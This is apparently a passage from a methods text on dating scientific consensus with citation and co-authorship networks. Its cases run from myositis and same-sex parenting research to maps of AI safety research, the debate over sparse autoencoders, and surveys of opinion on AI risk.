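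Critics mainly attacked the evidence behind the consensus. *New Vindication for the Regnerus Same-Sex Parenting Study*, a critic's newsletter article, cites a count of 47 studies from before 2010, of which only four used a random sample and most included fewer than fifty children of gay parents. Small samples weaken a finding of no difference. If a problem affects 10% of children in one group and 20% in another, a study with fifty children in each group will miss the difference about 70% of the time.

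adams and Light replied that this objection concedes that the consensus exists. They also pointed to a reanalysis of a population-based survey run by Mark Regnerus, a prominent critic, which they said supported the finding of no differences. Regnerus himself accepted the first point in Public Discourse (2016). He could see the consensus, he wrote, but thought its foundation was "more slipshod than rock-solid". Both sides therefore agreed that most of the field had accepted an answer, and disagreed about whether it should have.

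MercatorNet's *Highly publicised but tragically flawed* objected that citing a paper doesn't mean agreeing with it, noting that adams and Light themselves repeatedly cite Regnerus and another opponent, Loren Marks. This problem of unsigned links affects the end of the series, because Regnerus and Marks published their critiques in 2012 and several supporters of the consensus then cited Regnerus to rebut him. Such citations join the two sides and can keep modularity low while a dispute is reopening. The data also stop in March 2013, too early to show whether the critiques had a lasting effect. adams and Light accept that renewed argument could unsettle the field.

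### When selective citation looks like agreement

A dispute can meet a dating rule's criteria for settlement because authors have stopped citing the evidence against a claim. The neurologist Steven Greenberg documented a case in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. He searched 766 papers to build a network of citations about the claim that beta amyloid and related molecules build up in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He classified the citations as supportive (636), neutral (18) or critical (21). A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the question.

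Only 3% of the citations were critical, so the question would have counted as settled under a rule requiring that less than 5% be critical. Yet of the ten papers with original data, four supported the claim and six had results that weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each.

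All four supportive papers came from one laboratory. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands. Two other neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones and reported some of the molecules in other muscle diseases too. The laboratory rarely cited these results again, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than against rival researchers. Nobody published a refutation of the critical data.

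Review articles then spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold, to 220,553. The 777-fold figure exaggerates the growth because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites ten studies, those twenty citations create a hundred two-step paths.

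Some authors also misreported the findings of papers they cited. One study had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another 27 papers presented it as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact that the protein builds up before other damage occurs. Nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not address the timing.

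Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the equivalent critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, the papers ranked most influential based on citations. This was partly to be expected, since extra citations raise a paper's rank, but it shows that selective citation was enough to produce the one-sided ranking. Greenberg did not test the claim itself experimentally, and it could be true even though its reputation was undeserved.

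The cause of sporadic inclusion body myositis was still in dispute years later. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, argued that inflammation comes before degeneration. A 2023 review, *APP in the Neuromuscular Junction for the Development of Sarcopenia*, nevertheless described beta amyloid deposits as a classic feature of the disease.

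Most citation bias seems to be much milder. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, a study of research on a chemical used in plastics, found that papers reporting harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited, and noted that a meta-analysis of several fields had found a similar figure. If a literature had equal numbers of positive and negative studies, a ratio of 1.5 would give the positive ones 60% of the citations. The ratio in Greenberg's case was more than 20, so ordinary bias is more likely to exaggerate a majority than to create near-unanimity.

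The bias may also depend on how authors present their results. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, which covers research on childhood asthma, found that a study's stated conclusions seemed to affect how often it was cited, while the conclusions implied by its data did not. Anyone dating a settlement should therefore read the original studies, classify them by their data, and compare the average number of citations per study on each side. There are usually far fewer original studies than papers in the corpus.

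### Literatures that collapse

Criticism also stops when researchers lose interest in a subject. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, studied 28,504 biomedical subfields. Each consisted of a paper by an elite scientist and the articles that PubMed lists as similar. The team dated collapses with an explicit rule:

1. For each year, they took the number of citations the subfield received and subtracted the number from two years earlier.
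2. They subtracted the subfield's average two-year change from this figure and divided the result by the standard deviation of its two-year changes.
3. They recorded a collapse if the score was among the lowest 0.5% for all subfields and years, which meant below −2.64.
4. The average score after the drop also had to be negative, and the subfield's citations could not have peaked in 2019, the last year of data. If there were several sharp drops, they used the largest.

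Suppose a subfield's citations fall from 120 to 60 in two years, its average two-year change is +5, and the standard deviation is 20. Its score is (−60 − 5)/20 = −3.25. This counts as a collapse at the 0.5% and 0.25% (−2.91) cutoffs, but just misses the 0.1% cutoff (−3.26). The three cutoffs gave 4,480, 2,297 and 918 collapses. Because the cutoffs are percentiles, some scores will always fall below them, so the totals don't measure how common collapse is. The rule is still a good model for dating a settlement, since anyone can repeat it and check how much the results depend on the cutoff.

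Attention to a question can collapse before researchers have answered it. Piero Anversa's group had reported that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle after a heart attack. One of its papers, from 2002, had received 887 citations by 2019, more than half of them in the first five years. Other researchers could not replicate the experiments. In 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. The loss of confidence also hurt researchers who had used more rigorous methods and found reproducible mechanisms, and the wider question of how a heart might repair itself lost attention while it was still open.

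Kang and colleagues also looked for warning signs of collapse. They used co-authorship to estimate the social distance between papers, and averaged the distance between each subfield's papers and the papers citing them. Twenty years after the founding paper, 22.5% of the subfields in the lowest tenth for social distance had collapsed, compared with 9.1% in the highest tenth. Most subfields with low scores survived, so a low score alone doesn't show that a subfield will collapse. But if nearly all the support for an answer comes from a close circle of collaborators, readers have reason to check whether anyone else has tested it.

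A fall in citations is a poor guide to when researchers stopped working on a question. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields had papers that acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six such grants by the end of 2019.

### How review articles change the network

Reviews can lower modularity even if no one has changed their mind. The earlier network, with two groups of four coffee papers joined by a single link, had a modularity of 0.42. If a review cites all eight papers, the best division of the new network has a modularity of 0.24. A second review that also cites all eight lowers it to 0.19. The original papers and the links between them are unchanged, and the reviews might conclude that the two groups are irreconcilable.

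Reviews also affect what later authors cite. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) used about 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016 to estimate how being cited in an Annual Reviews journal, which invites experts to summarise their fields, affects an article's future citations. Among articles with at least one such citation, the median predicted effect of each review was a loss of nearly 40% of future citations, as later authors often cited the review instead. About 30% of the articles were predicted to gain citations.

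The team then compared co-citation networks from the seven years before a review with those from the seven years after. They did the same for about 6,500 similar sets of references from articles outside the Annual Reviews journals. Before a review, a typical network had several tight clusters with a few works connecting them. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and a small number of works became hubs that authors cited alongside everything else. Works that had connected the clusters were especially likely to become hubs.

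The average effects were small. Compared with the matched sets, the clustering score fell by 0.07 standard deviations and the average distance between works by 0.11. The fall in clustering was about three times as large when the team compared reviews with a general sample of articles, which suggests that many of these literatures would have become less clustered anyway. Reviewers may also choose subjects that are already converging, and matching can't fully rule this out.

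McMahan and McFarland did not measure modularity, partly because they consider measures based on automatically detected communities unreliable for comparing networks. But looser clusters around shared hubs would usually lower modularity, which a researcher using the dating method would interpret as growing consensus. The number of critical citations can also fall, because authors who cite the review instead of the original papers have fewer occasions to criticise those papers.

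As a simple precaution, researchers can calculate the series with and without reviews. If the settlement date differs by several years between the two, or modularity falls only after a major review, they should read papers from both sides before they call the dispute settled. Removing the reviews is only a partial correction, because they still influence later authors.

### A checklist for false settlement

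Criticism can disappear because researchers agree, because they abandon the question, or because one side leaves. The indicators used for dating can look the same in all three cases, but other evidence usually differs:

| What to check | Agreement | Abandonment | One side left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later papers | Many rely on the answer in other work | Few mention the question or rely on an answer | The remaining side relies on its own answer |
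| Former opponents | Many still publish on the subject and now accept the answer | Authors from both sides have moved to other subjects | One side has stopped publishing, or publishes elsewhere, with its views unchanged |
| Contrary results | Later work explains them or fails to reproduce them | Nobody follows them up | The remaining side ignores them |
| New tests | Unconnected teams get the same result | Hardly anyone runs them | They come mostly from one side and its collaborators |
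| Papers on the question | They decline while uses of the answer continue | They decline on both sides | They decline mainly on one side |

Following individual authors is often the quickest of these checks. Suppose 57 of the 60 papers in the latest window (95%) find that coffee does not cause pancreatic cancer, and that ten years earlier 40 authors had published papers reporting that it does. If 25 of them still work on the subject and 22 now report no effect, the field has probably come to agree. If only three still work on it and all three still report harm, most of the apparent agreement comes from authors leaving the subject. The overall stance share is 95% in both cases.

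Authors leave a dispute for many reasons, including retirement and lack of funding, so a departure doesn't prove that anyone was driven out. It also doesn't show that the remaining side is wrong. Researchers should describe a date based on departures only as a change in who was publishing.

### Confirming the date from outside

Textbooks, official statements and surveys can help confirm a date if they don't simply repeat the literature the date came from. Successive editions of a textbook can give a range of dates. If the 1996 edition presents a question as open and the 2002 edition states the answer without discussion, the authors probably came to regard it as settled between the two. Several textbooks are better than one, but their authors may copy from one another, as they seem to have done with the chemical forms that misled Watson.

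Official statements have exact dates but often come late. The ASA's brief and the *Pediatrics* statement both appeared in 2013, long after modularity had fallen in the literature on same-sex parenting. They show that professional bodies saw a consensus by then, but not when it formed. They also aren't an independent check on the dates from the smaller networks, because adams and Light built those networks from the references in these documents.

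A statement based on a meta-analysis should also be checked for social ties among the researchers who ran the trials. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, compared clinical trials in 1,962 systematic reviews and found that trials by socially close researchers had more similar results. Socially distant researchers were more likely to challenge statistically significant findings. Ten agreeing trials from one network of collaborators are therefore weaker confirmation than ten from unconnected teams.

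Of the three methods, only surveys can reach researchers who have stopped writing about a question. The questions should address the exact proposition, and the sample should include people who published on it in the past, since a survey of current authors would miss the side that stopped publishing. One survey measures opinion on one date, so dating a change takes at least two. If 55% of researchers accepted an answer in 1994 and 92% did in 2002, a settlement date of 1999 is plausible, while 1991 is probably too early.

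## Measuring disagreement within AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. They disagree about which risks matter most and which technical methods work. Several teams have mapped the field's papers, but most of the maps show topics or collaborations, which are easier to measure than disagreement.

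### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Some critics of AI safety argue that worrying about future catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some critics of AI ethics complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to act on. Roytburg and Miller built their map in five steps:

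1. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of 12 conferences.
2. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "interpretability", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "transparency".
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept the 6,442 papers whose main contribution was to safety or ethics.
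4. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by its total number of keywords. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed papers.
5. They scored authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, and linked people who had written together. Leaving out anyone with only one paper reduced the 20,690 authors to 4,564.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links between these authors joined people in the same field, a share they call homophily. They compared it with two kinds of random network, running each comparison 1,000 times. One kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but chose the partners at random. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind of random network.

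### Checking the 83.1%

Just over half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) had mixed scores, so the result depends on how the calculation treated them. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, but this can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper, because it would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics, so homophily would have been 100% without the mixed authors.

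Judging by the published figures, Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, presumably according to which keywords were more common. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If every author belongs to one of the two fields, then for each link between the fields there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a field is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

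The same ratios give the share of links expected within a field by chance. Safety authors have about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%, so random pairing would put about 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%, of links within a field. The actual share is about 33 percentage points higher, which gives this division a modularity of about 0.33.

But the method makes co-authors more likely to get the same label, because the papers that link them also determine their labels. Suppose two people have written only two papers, both together. One is about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules and has three safety keywords, and the other is about racial bias and has two ethics keywords. Both people score 3/5, so they count as safety researchers and their link counts as a collaboration within safety, even though they have worked in both fields. Neither random comparison corrects for this, since each breaks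 the connection between labels and shared papers. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

Papers with many authors also have a disproportionate effect. A paper with 20 authors can create 190 links, while one with three authors can create only three, so 83.1% of links may represent a quite different share of papers.

### Bridges between the fields

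Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. A small number of well-connected people lay on most of these chains:

| Share of shortest safety–ethics paths passing through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
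| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile. The table only weakly supports this. When the labels are shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few people have very many collaborators. The real bridges were also no more fragile than the random ones. Removing 200 authors reduced the top 5%'s share by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with random partners.

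The distances between researchers are also ambiguous. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within reach of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The high average for pairs within the same field comes from safety, where 23.6% can reach each other.

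### Separation is not disagreement

Even a perfect co-authorship map wouldn't show who disagrees. Two groups may share no papers, or not cite each other, only because they specialise in different topics. Opponents sometimes write a paper together to test their disagreement, and close collaborators can disagree for years. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites them as finding "citation homophily", but they did not analyse citations.

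The keywords also define the two fields before the analysis begins, because the language model only filters the corpus and the keywords sort the remaining papers by field. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could count as safety research if it used no ethics keywords. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model.

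Which papers count as AI safety depends heavily on the definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with safety defined narrowly as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar risks from highly capable systems. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety and Silva could match, only 27.3% met this definition, while 31% were about the reliability or explanation of ordinary models and 32% were general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Anyone using the 83.1% as evidence about AI safety in the narrow sense would first need to recalculate it with Silva's labels.

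### Other maps of the field

Most other maps concern what researchers study. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research since 2015 and considered most of the technical questions open. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the terms in the abstracts clustered into four specialties: safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and the human and social motives for safety. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) covers 281 papers on language technology, and its annotators initially needed 25 labels to describe what researchers were trying to align AI with. Two papers on "better alignment" may therefore be about different things.

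The closest thing to a measure of disagreement is by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers in full and scored them from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how directly a paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the other measured how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 or more counted as high:

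| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| High integration | Coexistence: 72 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| Low integration | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Radical confrontation: 32 papers |

Ethics papers were confrontational more often than safety papers (1.48% versus 0.34%), but only about 26 ethics papers and six safety papers directly rejected the other field's framing.

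These numbers are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but their scores were then no longer independent of the model's. Only 100 of the checked papers were a random sample of the disengaged group. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have misclassified up to about 3% of the rest of the group, or roughly 100 papers, which is three times the number of confrontations it found.

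Another model then coded the 163 papers outside the disengaged group for their stance on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 stances, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and 1.36% (17 stances) contested it. The share of disagreement is about 1% if only contested stances count, or about 28% if conditional acceptances count too. Nobody compared these codes with independent human judgements.

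The two fields' abstracts have become more similar in wording. This could mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform.

### Missing sources, newcomers and rare criticism

AI safety researchers often publish in places that citation databases cover poorly, such as company websites and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. None of the maps covers the forums systematically. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, partly because many had not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice, though merging duplicate versions would also prevent double counting. The conferences alone give a strange picture of the field. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found in them, only 28 were mainly about deception by AI systems, controlling systems that might resist control, tests for dangerous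 capabilities, or biological risks.

The field is also changing quickly. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, the latter being 59% of the six-year total. Research on understanding the inside of models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. A change in the disagreement rate over this period could easily come from the shift in topics. Tracking individual researchers' opinions is also hard, because 78% of authors in Roytburg and Miller's corpus had only one paper in it. A position could therefore become more popular because newcomers hold it, without anyone changing their mind.

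The greatest difficulty for a phrase search is that so few sentences are openly critical. The language technology papers that Liu and colleagues studied had about 37 citing sentences each, and Lamers and colleagues flagged 0.06% of citing sentences in mathematics and computer science. At those rates, the expected number of flagged sentences in Roytburg and Miller's corpus is:

6,442 × 37 × 0.0006 ≈ 143

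That is about 24 a year over six years. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. After a year with 24 flagged sentences, the next year's count would have to fall to 11 or rise to 41 to differ significantly at the usual 5% level, so the rate of disagreement could halve without being detected.

The yearly average also overstates how many sentences a phrase search would flag in the early years. Based on Silva's counts, the expected number is 0.75 in 2020 and 28 in 2025. The search would have a 47% chance of flagging none in 2020, so a trend starting that year would mean little.

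A classifier that recognised more kinds of criticism would detect smaller changes. If it flagged 2.4% of citing sentences, close to the rate of negative citations in immunology, it would find about 950 critical sentences a year, which could be enough to detect a change of about 9%. But it would have to exclude routine claims that a new method beats an older one, and AI-written citations could still lower the rate even if researchers' opinions stayed the same.

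### A narrow dispute: are sparse autoencoders useful?

A technical dispute with a clear question is easier to study than a whole field. One such dispute concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for recognisable features inside a language model. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary of features, in the hope that each item corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a negative opinion. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, training minimises the average of

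‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

Here h is the list of activations, b is a fixed offset, D is the dictionary, and z is how strongly each feature is present. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. Success at this task doesn't guarantee that the features are useful for anything else.

In early 2025 several researchers reported that sparse autoencoders often did no better than simpler methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find helped to detect particular concepts in a model's activations. Simple methods that did not use the features achieved similar results, though the team did not rule out that sparse autoencoders were useful for other tasks. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported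 in a forum post that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Position*, a June 2025 defence of sparse autoencoders, accepts that the negative results show the technique is weak at acting on known concepts, but argues that it is promising for discovering concepts nobody had specified. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and found that conclusions depended on the task and the method used for comparison. For example, some favourable results came from comparing sparse autoencoders with a classifier that used only the activations at the last word or word fragment. The advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added stronger alternatives that combined activations from the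 whole text.

A phrase search would barely register this dispute, since at the rates above it would flag about three sentences in 138 papers. *Position* says there has been "considerable debate" about the technique's usefulness, and the query for "debat*" would catch that sentence. The sentence cites the post by Smith and colleagues as an example, but it reports a divided field and doesn't dispute their result. The next sentence says that critics have pointed to results in which sparse autoencoders "underperform baselines", but the search would miss it because it contains none of the 13 signal terms. A trained classifier might catch both sentences, though neither is the authors' own criticism.

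The result of counting stances depends on the question. If coders asked only whether sparse autoencoders are useful, they would probably put the two negative studies on one side and *Position* on the other. Two narrower questions show much more agreement:

| Work | Do they beat simpler methods at detecting a known concept? | Do they help discover unknown concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | No, in the task tested | No position |
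| Kantamneni and colleagues | Not consistently | No position |
| *Position* | Mostly no | Yes |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | It depends on the task and the alternative | They can |

Co-authorship would not reveal opposing camps in this argument. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both negative studies and had also developed two widely used types of sparse autoencoder. Roytburg and Miller use "interpretability" as a safety keyword in their map, so the whole argument would probably fall inside safety, and every link between its participants would count as a sign of unity.

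A plain citation network would probably also show one community, because supporters and critics cite many of the same papers. Separating the two groups would require a signed network, and researchers would have to read the citing passages to find most of the critical links.

The choice of sources also affects the history. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider their results a good fit for a paper, so a corpus of conference papers would omit an important decision by a major laboratory. Roytburg and Miller left out the 2025 proceedings of the conference where the study by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared, so their corpus would lack that study too. *Position* came out as a preprint four months after the study but reached the same conference's proceedings only in 2026, according to the reference list of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Using conference dates would therefore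 make the reply look slower than it was.

Forum posts can also record changes of mind that papers leave out. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the probing study, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. The paper itself shows only the negative stance.

It is too early to date a settlement of the dispute over sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) tests whether they beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examines whether the tests used to evaluate them are sound. If other laboratories follow Google DeepMind in moving to other subjects, criticism will fall even if the question about discovery stays open.

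### A feasible study

A study of convergence in AI safety research could begin with a few propositions and about 300 papers. If two people each spent 15 minutes coding every paper, the work would take 150 hours in total. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a small precedent, sets out a plan for two coders to check at least 30 alignment papers for five research practices. In a pilot with ten papers, none had independent verification. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, which is a good reason to use a larger sample.

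The propositions should be specific enough for researchers on both sides to accept the wording. Three suitable ones are:

- With the same training data, sparse autoencoder features detect a chosen concept better than a linear probe does.
- Sparse autoencoders reveal concepts that researchers had not specified, and these hold up on new data.
- Developers can combine people's conflicting values into a single target for training an AI system.

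Safety and ethics researchers do engage with each other on the last point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 37.5% of the confrontational papers dealt with learning human preferences or rewards, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Some of the confrontational papers questioned whether such a target is possible.

The corpus should include conference papers, journal articles, preprints, company reports and forum posts. To keep the forum material manageable, the team could include only posts that report new results or that at least two papers in the corpus cite. It should save a copy of each post, since authors can edit them later. It should also merge versions of the same work under the date of the first. Before searching, the team should assemble a benchmark set of about 20 known papers from each side of each proposition.

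Coders would then record each paper's stance without seeing its authors or date. With 50 papers taking a position in each period, a shift from an even split would have to be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The team should combine years that have fewer than 50 such papers.

The coders would also read every citation between papers with opposite stances and mark whether it disputes the cited paper's answer to the proposition. This is practical because opposing papers are a small part of the corpus. With 100 such citations in each period, a fall in the critical share from 30% to 15% would be clear. Finally, the team would follow authors who took a position in more than one period, using their forum posts as well as their papers.

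The team should publish its rules before coding begins. Reasonable ones would be:

| Indicator | Convergence | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | One answer gains at least 20 points and reaches 80% of papers that take a position | Each answer keeps at least 30% |
| Authors present in both periods | Most of those who change adopt the leading answer | Few change, or equal numbers change in each direction |
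| Citations between opponents | The critical share falls by at least half | The critical share stays the same or rises |
| Evidence | Both sides discuss most of the same experiments | Each side leaves out most of the other's experiments |

The team would report convergence on a proposition only if the stance indicator, the author indicator and at least one other indicator all showed it. The same rule would apply to division, and any other result would count as unclear. If fewer than 20 authors appeared in both periods, the team could report that the literature had changed, but not that researchers had changed their minds.

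The study should then repeat the analysis without forum posts and without papers by newcomers. Suppose support for the discovery proposition rises from 50% to 80% in the full corpus but only from 50% to 55% among papers by established authors. The rise would come mainly from new researchers, and the dispute among the original participants would be largely unchanged.

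## Measuring convergence and polarization in the public debate about AI risk

Much of the argument about whether AI could cause a catastrophe takes place outside scientific papers, in social media posts, blogs, open letters, newspaper columns and testimony to legislatures. A search of Web of Science would miss all of these. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and one post in his thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. That same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

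The debate about AI risk also differs from the one about coffee because it concerns forecasts and values as well as findings. Researchers can't run a trial to test a forecast about the next fifty years, and two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% may disagree about whether that justifies slowing AI development. Researchers therefore need to know what probabilities people give, what policies they want and how they treat their opponents.

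### Spread, distance, peaks and hostility

Suppose researchers ask 100 people for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. They could then measure disagreement in four ways:

- Spread is how far apart the answers are overall, usually expressed as the standard deviation or as the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
- Distance between groups is the difference between the groups' averages or medians. The groups should be defined by something other than the answers, such as profession.
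- A distribution has two peaks if the answers gather around two values, with few in between.
- Hostility is the share of one group's references to the other that attack people instead of disputing their claims.

You can't tell from the spread of answers whether they form two peaks. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", half the respondents might choose 2 and half 4, or the five answers might get 7%, 22%, 42%, 22% and 7% of responses, in that order. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases, but only the first group is divided into camps.

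One statistic for detecting two peaks is the bimodality coefficient:

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how much extreme answers contribute to the spread. An even distribution gives about 0.56, and researchers often take a higher value as a sign of two peaks. The divided group scores 1 and the other group 0.37. But if 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% choose the five answers in order, the coefficient is 0.75, although there is only one peak. Estimates of AI risk often have this lopsided shape, with many low answers and a long tail of high ones, so it is safer to plot the estimates.

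The four measures can also move in different directions. Suppose 50 sceptics all give 10% and 50 worried people all give 30%. A year later, half the sceptics give 5% and half give 25%, while half the worried people give 15% and half give 35%. The groups' averages are now 15% and 25%, so the distance between them has halved, from 20 points to 10. But the standard deviation has risen from 10 points to about 11, and the two peaks have disappeared. If the share of hostile references has also risen from 10% to 30%, the groups have become more polarized in how they treat each other even though their forecasts have converged.

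### When the membership changes

A group's average can move even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 50 people put the risk at 5% and 50 put it at 35%, for an average of 20%. Then 50 newcomers join:

| Group | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Distance between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 people | 20% | 20% | 15 points | 30 points |
| With 50 newcomers at 5% | 15% | 5% | 14 points | 30 points |
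| With 50 newcomers at 35% | 25% | 35% | 14 points | 30 points |

In the second row, the average and the spread have both fallen, which could easily pass for growing agreement that the risk is low. If nobody leaves, the change in the average has two parts:

change = change among original members + newcomers' share × (newcomers' average − original members' new average)

In this example, the sum is 0 + ⅓ × (5 − 20), or −5 points. Researchers can calculate the two parts separately only if they know which answers came from people they had asked before.

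Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so the gap is weak evidence of how opinion changed.

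### Repeated surveys of different people

Recent polls suggest wide support for caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A month earlier, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The concern crossed party lines. The two polls asked about different things, so the difference between their percentages does not measure the distance between researchers and the public.

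The longest survey series on researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the latest survey, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome in both 2016 and 2022. In 2023 the median was 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth, according to the AI Impacts *FAQ*.

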